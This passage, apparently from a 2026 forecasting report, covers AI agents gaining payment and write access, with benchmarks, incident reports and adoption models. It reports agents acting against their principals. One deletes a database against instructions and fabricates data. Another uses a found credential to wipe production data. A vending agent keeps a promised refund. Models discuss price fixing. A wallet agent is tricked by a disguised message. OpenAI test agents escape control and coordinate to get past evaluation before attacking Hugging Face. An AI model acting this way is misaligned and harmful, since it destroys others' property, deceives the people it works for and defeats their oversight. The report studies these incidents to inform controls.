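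PYMNTS reports that 37 percent of the heaviest AI users already rely on AI more than on any other tool to handle their money. This needn't contradict Wurster, because these users are an enthusiastic minority, and someone who asks a chatbot how to pay off a credit card is managing finances with AI without giving it access to anything. PYMNTS also found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

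The refusals don't stop agents from spending money elsewhere. An agent that buys shoes with a card number the shop already has on file never logs in to the bank, which sees an ordinary card payment. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can make purchases, but only through accounts the user connects. A forecaster would most want to know how many purchases they make and what share users approve one by one. Outside agents will probably handle many card purchases before a large US bank lets them send a transfer.

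### What companies keep to themselves

Companies have good reasons not to announce their most permissive uses of agents. If a business disclosed that its agent pays any invoice under $5,000 without review, criminals would know to send forged invoices below that amount. Its auditors might also question the practice, and its competitors might copy it. Communications departments have usually reviewed the case studies that do appear, and they have a strong incentive to mention the human who approves each transaction. So the public examples from BNY and Centalion may make corporate finance look more cautious than it is, while the usage figures make it look more automated.

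A bank is unlikely to issue a press release when an agent restarts a server or corrects a delivery address, but a single payment by an agent can still make the news. Public announcements therefore probably miss a larger share of agents' write access in operational systems than in financial ones.

Published cases can't be used to estimate how many companies give agents this authority unless we know what share of those companies disclose it. Suppose researchers found published cases of agents paying suppliers within limits at ten of 10,000 large companies. If one in ten companies that allow this disclose it, about 100 companies allow it, or 1 percent. If only one in a hundred disclose it, the figure is about 1,000 companies, or 10 percent. That range is slightly wider than the 1 to 9 percent range from the surveys, so the disclosures give little reason to change the starting value of 4 percent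 for the ledger and payments.

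## Controlled tests: how reliably agents handle payments and records

Company announcements show what write access companies have given agents, but not why they have given so little. Agents may still make too many mistakes, in which case companies will grant more access as models improve. Or agents may already be good enough for some of the work, and companies may lack proof of this or controls they trust. Tests in which researchers know the right outcome in advance help to distinguish between these explanations.

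### One request, two right answers

An agent in accounts payable can usually open more records and pay more people than any one employee is allowed to. This creates what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds authority on behalf of many people uses it for someone who lacks it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations for this weakness. Each of its 100 tasks uses a pair of simulated companies. In nearly every pair, the user's request and the agent's starting information are identical, and only a fact in the company's records determines whether the request is authorized.

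Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent can look up the payment policy, check whether the recipient has passed verification, open the recipient's confidential bank details and submit the payment. It should pay if the recipient has passed, and otherwise refuse without opening the bank details. An agent that opens them while still looking up the policy fails, even if it then refuses to pay.

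To pass a pair, an agent must do no harm in either company and complete the work in the authorized one. An agent that always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random between acting and refusing would pass about a quarter of the pairs. Software scores each run from the log of tool calls and the final state of the records.

| Model | Pairs passed | Unauthorized action or disclosure | Unauthorized reading only | Authorized work completed |
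|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.0% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 1.2% | 9.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 31.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 30.8% | 8.1% | 16.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 1.5% | 34.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.5% | 1.9% | 35.7% | 55.8% |
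| GPT 6 Luna | 13.7% | 16.7% | 24.7% | 44.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 35.9% | 26.0% | 63.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 10.3% | 32.8% | 28.0% | 59.2% |

The second column matters most for write access, and the leading models do much better on it than they do overall. Gemini 4 Neon never took an unauthorized action, and it would pass 92.7 percent of pairs if reading a protected record too early didn't count as a failure. GPT 6.2 Astra rarely read or acted without authorization, but it refused or put off 31.8 percent of legitimate requests.

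If 100 of a company's 10,000 monthly payment requests were unauthorized, an agent with Astra's error rates would make two improper payments and send about 3,100 legitimate requests back to staff. Real invoices should be much easier than the test tasks, because Zhao and Lin used trial runs on models to select those tasks and make them harder. Still, a finance team might stop using Astra because it sends back too many legitimate requests. Neon made no improper payments in 292 runs in the unauthorized companies, but by the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 1 percent.

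Zhao and Lin also wrote 24 new tasks and finalized them before running four of the models. On the 12 tasks where looking things up was harmless, all four models passed every pair. On the other 12, which restricted what the agent could read, they passed between 31 and 86 percent of pairs. A checklist of about 60 words naming the policy and the conditions to confirm raised every model to at least 97 percent. With so few tasks, only the weakest model's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

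The checklist works only if somebody already knows which rules apply, which is usually the case for supplier payments. A company can also build the rule into its software, as Microsoft has with Business Central's block on new suppliers. Companies can therefore fix much of this weakness without waiting for a better model.

### Closing the books

At the end of each month, accountants reconcile accounts, record missing expenses and correct errors before they finalize the figures. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this work. Mercor, which sells data for training AI, built the test with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. For the July version, 42 accounting experts helped create 160 tasks set at ten fictional companies. The agents had accounting software, spreadsheets and email, and had to find the relevant files themselves. A language model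 graded each answer against about 14 criteria, and its grades matched those of human experts 97 percent of the time.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6 percent of tasks fully right on all eight attempts. For 58 percent of tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer on any attempt.

Scores have since risen. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4 percent in November 2026. The test now has 100 tasks, so the 15-point rise since July may partly reflect a change in difficulty. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still reports that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

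The failures were mostly errors of judgment. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found none caused by misusing a tool. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released a restricted balance of $15,000. An agent that made this mistake with write access would post an entry that looks correct but misstates what the organization may spend.

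These scores understate what an agent could do in an ordinary office, because Mercor selected tasks on which earlier models did badly, and the agents had no person to ask when something was unclear. But the grader checked only the agent's final message, not its changes to the accounting software, so an agent could lose no points for posting the wrong figure if it reported the right one.

Agents also have to beat conventional software. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) generated a full year of records for fictional Brazilian companies, planted errors in them, and priced each system's mistakes using legal fines and the cost of investigating false alarms. The agents looked for errors but did not post corrections. With clean scans, mistakes by a fixed set of rules combined with text-recognition software cost an average of 108 reais per company, compared with 5,699 for the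 best agent. With badly degraded scans, the difference was smaller, at 4,937 reais for the rules and 5,986 for the best agent.

In a later, exploratory round, the best arrangement used a language model only to transcribe each page and left the checking to fixed rules. It cost less than a combination of rules and an agent at 54 of 60 companies, and the same at the other six. A company could automate payments this way without giving an agent write access, because the model would only read invoices and the rules would release the money.

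### Refunds and running a shop

Customer service gives agents both financial and operational authority, such as settling a disputed charge and then updating the customer's account. Mercor publishes results for τ³-Banking, a test by the AI company Sierra with 97 customer-support tasks governed by more than 700 policy documents. Agents are scored on the changes they make in the bank's simulated systems, so they can't pass just by sending a convincing reply. Kimi K3.1 Pro led in November 2026 with 59.8 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 58.1 percent. The margins of error are 8 to 9 points, so the two are effectively tied. An agent can fail a task by doing too little, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean it issued a wrongful refund.

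Vending-Bench 2, by the testing company Andon Labs, tests how agents run a whole business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Its score is its average final bank balance across five runs.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that, in a test of running a vending machine business early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 and GPT 5.2 with $3,591. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 by August. The August agents competed with one another, so the amounts are not strictly comparable. They also discussed fixing prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

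A higher balance doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with refunds. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". It could have paid, but withholding the refund raised its score. More capable models haven't reliably behaved better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as an improvement on earlier models that had shown deceptive behavior, and the later Claude Fable 5 as a step back.

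Agents did worse running a real shop than they did in simulations. Futurism reports that in 2025 two agents ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices with a starting balance of $1,000. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Those models are now old, and the simulation results suggest that newer ones would manage stock much better.

### Why a 27-hour time horizon doesn't settle the matter

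METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of tasks they can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours. A model that can complete tasks of that length cannot necessarily be trusted with an invoice that takes a clerk five minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a month's payments are not one long task either.

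METR's standard method fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of human working time. If t is the length of a task, h the time horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then

odds of failure = (t / h)ᵇ.

For a five-minute invoice and a 27-hour horizon, t/h is 1/324. Taking three illustrative values of b, an agent would get about 530 of 10,000 invoices wrong with b = 0.5, about 31 with b = 1, and fewer than two with b = 1.5. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could therefore be very bad or very good at handling payments, depending on b.

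The curve may also be unreliable for tasks as short as processing an invoice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Payments need a success rate well above 99 percent, but METR gives no horizon even for 99 percent, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

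Even at lower reliability, agents perform worse on messy work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that estimates of time horizons at 80 percent success based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for real work inside the company. For Google, the ratio was 41.

### Ten wrong payments a month

At 10,000 payments a month, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten wrong payments. Whether that is tolerable depends on their size. Suppose a clerk takes one minute to approve a payment and costs the company $30 an hour, or 50 cents per approval. If the clerk would catch every error and the company never recovers a wrong payment, approval is worth its cost only above

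break-even payment = cost of one approval / error rate.

Skipping approval saves $0.50 per payment, so if an agent makes 1 error in 1,000 payments, it saves money only on payments below $500. That limit rises to $5,000 at 1 error in 10,000 and falls to $50 at 1 in 100. In the earlier example, a company's agent pays its 6,000 smallest invoices, which average $200 each. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would save $3,000 a month in approvals and lose about $1,200 on six wrong payments. Dropping approval for the other 4,000 invoices, which average $12,200, would save $2,000 but lose about $49,000. An agent doesn't have to be nearly perfect to work within a low limit, but each tenfold rise in the limit requires a tenfold fall in the error rate.

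Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 payments without an error, by the rule of three, or about 47,000 with one error. None of the tests above is nearly that large. A perfect score on 100 tasks would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 percent, and a rate just under that could still mean almost 300 wrong payments a month at a volume of 10,000.

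A company can gather the evidence safely by keeping the agent at "execute with approval" and counting how often clerks correct it. This takes three months at 10,000 payments a month but five years at 500, so smaller firms would have to rely on records that a software vendor pools from many customers. The count misses any errors the clerks overlook, so someone should also recheck a sample of the payments they approved. Evidence about one model is less applicable to the next, and Anthropic released two successors to Claude Fable 5 between June and November 2026.

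Clerks make mistakes too, so the fair standard is the error rate of the people the agent would replace. A company can estimate its clerks' error rate by rechecking past payments, but this also takes a large sample. If auditors find ten errors in 10,000 payments, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. An agent may also repeat a mistake that a clerk might make only once, such as misreading every invoice with the same unusual layout. The rule of three assumes independent errors, so a test of 30,000 payments to the same few suppliers is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

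### What the tests leave out

An error rate measured on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how well an agent resists fraud, because criminals can keep altering a forged invoice until one version gets through and then send it again. Zhao and Lin include requests from impostors, but they assume the company's own records are trustworthy and leave out malicious instructions hidden in documents. The dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench are simulated and have no real company's bank account to target.

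Tests also simplify the paperwork. *FinBalance* (2026), a bookkeeping benchmark, gives models clean text, so it doesn't measure how they handle crooked scans or handwritten corrections. Mercor's accounting tasks leave out tax and companies that use several currencies. Rare cases like these may cause a large share of a real agent's errors.

Real firms have checks that the tests lack. In Zhao and Lin's simulated companies, the systems carry out whatever the agent submits. A real ERP system could reject a duplicate invoice or a payment to an unverified account. If such checks catch 90 percent of an agent's errors, ten wrong payments a month become one. They help much less against a good forgery, which may get past both the agent and the checks.

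### Ability or permission

Agents clearly lack the ability to handle a full month-end close, since even the best models seldom complete a single hard task without a mistake. For small, routine payments, the obstacle seems to be a lack of proof and controls. All four models in the controlled experiment applied payment and access rules almost perfectly once they knew what to check, and the break-even calculations allow for some errors.

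Software development is further evidence that companies don't wait for near-perfect scores. On FrontierCode, where graders judge whether a code change is good enough for a real project to accept, Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 54.6 percent. This score is close to the best ones for banking support, though the tests may differ in difficulty. Yet by the earlier estimates, far more organizations let agents act within limits in operational systems than in finance, where mistakes are harder to catch and reverse.

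*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) argues that companies often distrust agents because their own controls are immature, even when the model is strong enough. The report offers no data, but its proposed remedy is consistent with the test results. An agent may prepare a $75,000 payment, but the company's systems hold it until the required approval exists. If this is right, a large increase in accounting scores would do less to persuade companies to give agents payment authority than a vendor shipping such controls and publishing error rates from millions of real payments.

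## Incident reports: what has gone wrong and whether it slows adoption

The documented accidents of 2025 and 2026 also point to weak controls more than weak models. In most of them, the agent had far more access than its task required. Where the response is known, the company or its vendor usually tightened a control and kept using agents.

### Deleted databases and broken services

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which sells tools that write software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his live database although he had told it not to change any code. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, adds that the agent made up data to cover the error. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin he could not roll the database back, but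 that he recovered the data by hand.

The agent had unrestricted access to that database. Lemkin's instruction was only text, which a model can fail to follow. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which limits the agent whether or not it follows instructions. Replit also improved its rollback system and announced a "planning-only" mode, which amounts to the "draft" level.

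PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses, had a worse accident in April 2026. Its coding agent was supposed to work in a test environment, but when it had a credential problem, it found a key on a developer's machine and used it to delete the live database and the backups in nine seconds. Writing for Railway, which hosted the data, Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the key gave the maximum possible access. Before the accident, a manager at PocketOS could have said in good faith that the agent worked only on test systems.

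The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and completely stopped some customers' business, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Accounts conflict on whether any data was permanently lost. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report for the data-security company Cyera, write that some recent data was, while Abdelwahab says Railway recovered everything. Railway held the disaster backups, so it should know what was recovered, but it also had a reputation to protect. People using Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. Within days, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour window (Railway, 2026).

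Whether an outage is called an "AI incident" can depend on who is describing it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its Kiro agent change a live system. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review their changes. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose the deletion and the role allowed it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

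Amazon's online store had several outages in March 2026, and press reports tied them to AI-written code. Amazon says only one involved any AI tool. In that case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the tool contributed to an outage without needing write access, because the engineer, who had access, trusted it.

Some losses were permanent. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent with unlimited rights that mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026. Backups restored only part of the data. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the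 agent had access to the production server and the season can't air.

### Money sent by mistake or by trickery

The best-documented financial accidents involve cryptocurrency, where transfers are public and no bank can recall them. Lobstar Wilde is an agent that an OpenAI employee built to manage and hand out its own tokens. In February 2026 a stranger asked it for a small sum. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent should have sent 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. They were worth roughly $250,000 on paper, but there were so few buyers that the recipient could sell only about $40,000 worth. At the same paper price, the intended gift was worth about $250, so a cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked the mistaken one.

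In May 2026 an attacker took tokens from a wallet that Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had set up automatically for Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer functions, then triggered the transfer with a disguised message. An outsider had raised the agent's permission level, a change that no survey of settings would have recorded. About 80 percent of the money came back. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the recovery depended on coordination after the transfer and that no limit was in place beforehand.

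Halamish and Tokarev describe smaller cases. One user told a coding agent to close a single trading position, and the agent moved about 1,446 dollar-linked tokens between the user's own accounts without permission. Another agent, given money to trade, lost 62 percent of it in 17 days. They also list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill, each for $47,000. Because the sums are identical, at least two of these reports probably describe the same event.

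Wrong refunds and orders are the incidents closest to ordinary company finance, and the evidence on them is the thinnest. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarizes a CNBC report about a customer service agent that granted unauthorized refunds to earn good reviews, and a drinks manufacturer that produced too many cans because its system did not recognize holiday labels. It names neither company and gives no figures for the losses. Such errors can go unnoticed for weeks because each refund looks normal on its own.

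| Case | Permission level held | Loss | Reversed? | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unrestricted on the live database | Database | Yes | Separate live databases, better rollback, planning-only mode |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Unrestricted within an operator's role | 13-hour outage of one service | Service restored | Peer review for production access |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Apparently unrestricted | $250,000 on paper | No return known | None known |
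| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unrestricted, through a key it found | Database, 30-hour outage | Yes, according to the host | 48 hours to undo deletions |
| Grok's wallet, May 2026 | Unrestricted once unlocked | About $150,000 | About 80% | None known |
| Live database taken for a test one, July 2026 | Unrestricted | Database | Partly | None known |
| Swedish TV show, October 2026 | Write access to the production server | Finished season | No | None known |
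| Customer service refunds, undated | Paid refunds without approval | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Nearly all of these agents were at or near the "unrestricted" level. The cases are therefore a strong argument against that level but weak evidence about "execute within limits". They also understate the problems at "execute with approval", because when a clerk approves an agent's wrong payment, the company will probably record the error as the clerk's.

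### What incident counts can show

Incident databases are good for learning how accidents happen and poor for measuring how often. The number of public incidents is a product:

public incidents = agents in use × accidents per agent × share of accidents that become public.

Halamish and Tokarev started from 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a language model, and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases of damage involving agents at organizations, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. Only 27 cases fell between January and November 2025, about 2.5 a month, and a sharp rise began in December. If those 27 are among the 188 without an outside attacker, then at most 161 of the 188 fell between December and May, or about 27 a month.

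That would be an elevenfold rise at most. If overall agent use grew fivefold, roughly as the number of Codex users did in the first half of 2026, and journalists became twice as likely to report an accident, the count would rise tenfold with no change in the accident rate. Halamish and Tokarev link the surge to wider use of coding agents.

The three main groups contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, a total of 218, so some of the 188 cases must appear in more than one. The set also includes stalled robotaxis, which have nothing to do with agents in a company's software. Deletions and service disruptions make up 95 cases and financial harm 19, a ratio of five to one. This doesn't show that agents are safer with money, because with the starting values of 30 percent for operational systems and 4 percent for finance, the same accident rate would produce a ratio of about seven to one. Most of the financial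 examples described are runaway bills and trading losses, not payments to suppliers.

Database entries can also exaggerate the harm, because editors and software write them while the first alarming reports are circulating. The OECD's entry on Replit refers to permanent data loss, though Lemkin got his data back. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) likewise lists "significant data loss". Both entries are labeled as having AI-generated summaries. In the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, the entry on Grok's wallet lists the alleged developers, the people harmed, the systems involved and the date. A researcher has to read the linked news stories to learn what permissions the agent had or how much money was recovered.

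The larger distortion is undercounting, because companies can keep most accidents private. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which two thirds of organizations reported an incident linked to agents within a year, far more than public databases could contain. Customers often notice a deleted database because it takes a service offline, but a company can quietly recover or write off a duplicate payment of $8,000, and its finance chief has good reason not to mention it. The lack of well-documented supplier payments gone wrong could therefore mean either that they are rare or that companies hide them.

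### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the most serious incident of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its control in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had authorized the agents to access Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which draws on METR's investigation. Some 1,200 agents traded more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not approved, trying to work out how to get past the evaluation. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the attack on August 26 (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

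By then OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) stresses that the hacked company pays for the clean-up in such a case.

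The break-in is only indirect evidence about whether companies will let agents pay bills. A forecast of write access concerns authority that organizations grant, and these agents took authority they had not been given. They were also working on a hacking test, which differs from an invoice agent's routine work of matching bills to orders. But a spending limit protects a company only if the agent can't get around it, so the break-in is a reason to enforce limits in the payment system, outside the agent's reach. The break-in may matter more through its effect on courts, regulators and insurers.

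### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A failure at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, shows how software that moves money can cause the kind of costly accident that some people expect to halt adoption. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), the US securities regulator, which settled with the firm, Knight moved a section of code in its order-routing software in 2005. The move broke an old function that Knight no longer meant to use but had never removed. In late July 2012, while preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program, Knight installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the broken function.

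When the market opened on August 1, the router could not detect that an order had already been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and, according to Courthouse News, was left with an unintended net $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

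Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts. An agent's monitoring log is equally useless if no one is assigned to read it.

The SEC brought the case under its market access rule of 2010, which requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to control the risks. It was the first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC found that Knight:

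- had no adequate check just before orders left for the market, such as comparing them with the orders that had come in;
- relied on financial controls that could not stop orders once the firm's total exceeded its preset capital limit;
- did not link the account that received the mistaken trades to automated controls on its overall exposure;
- lacked adequate procedures for installing and testing code, and for guiding staff in an emergency;
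- mostly checked whether existing controls worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents;
- did not describe its controls adequately in writing, and left out a required statement from its chief executive that they complied with the rule.

The second finding involves the same problem as the fifty payments of $4,900, but on a much larger scale. Each order may look acceptable even when the total is ruinous.

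Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight paid a $12 million penalty, under 3 percent of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and Finextra notes that it later merged with Getco, another automated trading firm. The SEC did not restrict automated trading in general, and the practice remained standard on US exchanges. The rule helped because it let the regulator punish missing controls without deciding whether machines should trade at all.

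The analogy is imperfect because an equally costly accident with agents would come at a much earlier stage of adoption, when firms can easily wait, and could cause a longer delay than Knight's did. By 2012 a large broker could not have gone back to manual trading without losing its business, whereas a finance team whose agent prepares payments for a clerk can keep the clerk in place.

### Whether anyone pulled back

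No study has tracked agents' permissions at the same companies before and after one of these incidents, so the evidence comes from sales and usage, which show no halt in adoption. After the Kiro outage, Amazon reported strong customer growth for the tool, according to the Financial Times. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a return of human and procedural checks at Amazon's online shop, but no plan to abandon AI. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

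Weekly Codex use among business customers' engineers grew fivefold from February to June 2026, a period that included Amazon's shop outages and the loss of PocketOS's database. A short delay could still go unnoticed in growth that fast. At a steady growth rate, losing two weeks would have left the June figure at about 5^(3.5/4), or 4.1, times February's. Detecting such a delay would require knowing how much use would have grown without the incidents. More users also doesn't mean looser permissions, since a company could add developers while requiring approval of every command.

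OpenAI's pauses affected its research but not its product releases. It launched Dots in September and opened them to more subscribers 16 days after California sued. In finance, the use of agents for cash flow was low before most of these accidents and stayed low. The clearest tightening of permissions came when four US financial firms refused to let outside agents move money. They did this after a product launch by Meta, not after a known theft.

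Companies sometimes abandon automated systems that make mistakes. According to ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, McDonald's ended a three-year trial of automated drive-through ordering after the public mocked its wrong orders. Quitting was easy because this was an early system doing a job that staff could take back the same day.

### The kind of accident that would matter

The size of a loss alone seems to have little effect on adoption. Automated trading continued after the Knight loss, which was about 3,000 times the sum taken from Grok's wallet. The known losses from agents are too small to change the plans of a company with $1 billion in revenue, so the claim that a catastrophe would stop adoption remains untested for agents.

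Irreversibility matters because it rules out the simplest remedy. Railway could respond to a deleted database by making deletions reversible for 48 hours. Banks can't easily do the same for payments, because suppliers want payments to be final. Harm to outsiders adds a different kind of pressure. A company that loses its own data can decide to keep using agents, but the car rental businesses that depended on PocketOS had not chosen the risk, and neither had Hugging Face. Outsiders can sue, or complain to someone with the power to act.

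An incident would probably slow adoption most if many other companies were exposed to the same cause. Other firms could dismiss Knight's failure because they did not run its router, but they could not dismiss a forged invoice that fooled a payables agent used by thousands of companies. Insurers worry about this shared exposure, which they call accumulation risk, as PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) explains. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will hardly ever pay more than $20 million. If one flaw hits every firm at once, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion. An insurer might respond by refusing to cover payments that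 no person has approved. Insurers already expect multimillion-dollar claims over rogue agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI CEOs Could Be Held Liable For Rogue Model Actions* (2026).

A regulator can respond to one firm's accident by imposing a requirement on all firms. After Knight Capital's accident, the SEC required controls. It could have ordered a halt instead, and a regulator facing simultaneous losses at many companies would have more reason to do so. A software vendor could act faster by releasing an update that turns approvals back on, and most of its customers would keep using their agents.

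Such an event is best treated as a separate scenario in a forecast. A reasonable guess is that there is a 15 percent chance by the end of 2028 of an accident with a shared cause, irreversible losses and intervention by a regulator or major vendor, and that agents would then stay at the lower permission level for about 12 months. The expected delay to unsupervised payments is therefore 0.15 × 12, or 1.8 months, though the actual delay would be either close to zero or about a year.

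## Past adoption curves: robotic process automation, cloud computing and automated trading

A one-year pause after a serious accident would matter a great deal if agents would otherwise take three years to spread through finance departments, and much less if they would take fifteen. Earlier technologies give some idea of which timeline is more likely. Robotic process automation (RPA) gave scripted software its own logins to accounting systems, cloud computing moved company records onto suppliers' machines, and automated trading let computers spend money without anyone approving each order.

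### The logistic curve and its inputs

An adoption curve plots the share of organizations using a technology over time. It often looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. The usual formula for that shape is the logistic curve,

s(t) = K / (1 + ((K − s0)/s0) e^(−rt)),

where s(t) is the share after t years. The starting share, s0, is the share at time zero, and a higher s0 shifts the whole curve earlier. The growth rate, r, determines how steeply the curve climbs. While few firms have adopted, the share grows by a factor of about e^r a year, so an r of 0.5 means a doubling roughly every 17 months. The ceiling, K, is the share at which the curve levels off.

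To estimate r, divide the share of firms that have adopted by the share that eventually will but haven't yet, which is s/(K − s). On a logistic curve this ratio grows by the same factor, e^r, every year. Given a ceiling, two surveys are therefore enough:

r = [ln(s2/(K − s2)) − ln(s1/(K − s1))] / years between the surveys.

Early data can't show where adoption will level off. Two hypothetical technologies both start at 4 percent of firms. The first has a ceiling of 90 percent and a growth rate of 0.5, and the second has a ceiling of 30 percent and a growth rate of 0.6. They reach 6.4 and 6.6 percent after one year, and both reach 10.1 percent after two. No survey of a few hundred people could tell them apart at that stage. After ten years, the first is at 79 percent and the second is at 30.

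AI adoption in finance departments may have followed a similar pattern. Gartner (2025) found that 37 percent of departments used AI in 2023, 58 percent in 2024 and 59 percent in 2025. A curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, fitted to the first two figures, would have predicted 76 percent for 2025. That 17-point miss is much larger than the 2025 survey's margin of sampling error, which is about 7 points with 183 respondents. Adoption may have levelled off near 60 percent, or it may have paused before rising again.

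The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a refinement in 1969 that separates firms that adopt for their own reasons from firms that imitate others. In the Bass model, the fraction of the remaining future adopters who adopt in a given year is about

p + q × (s/K),

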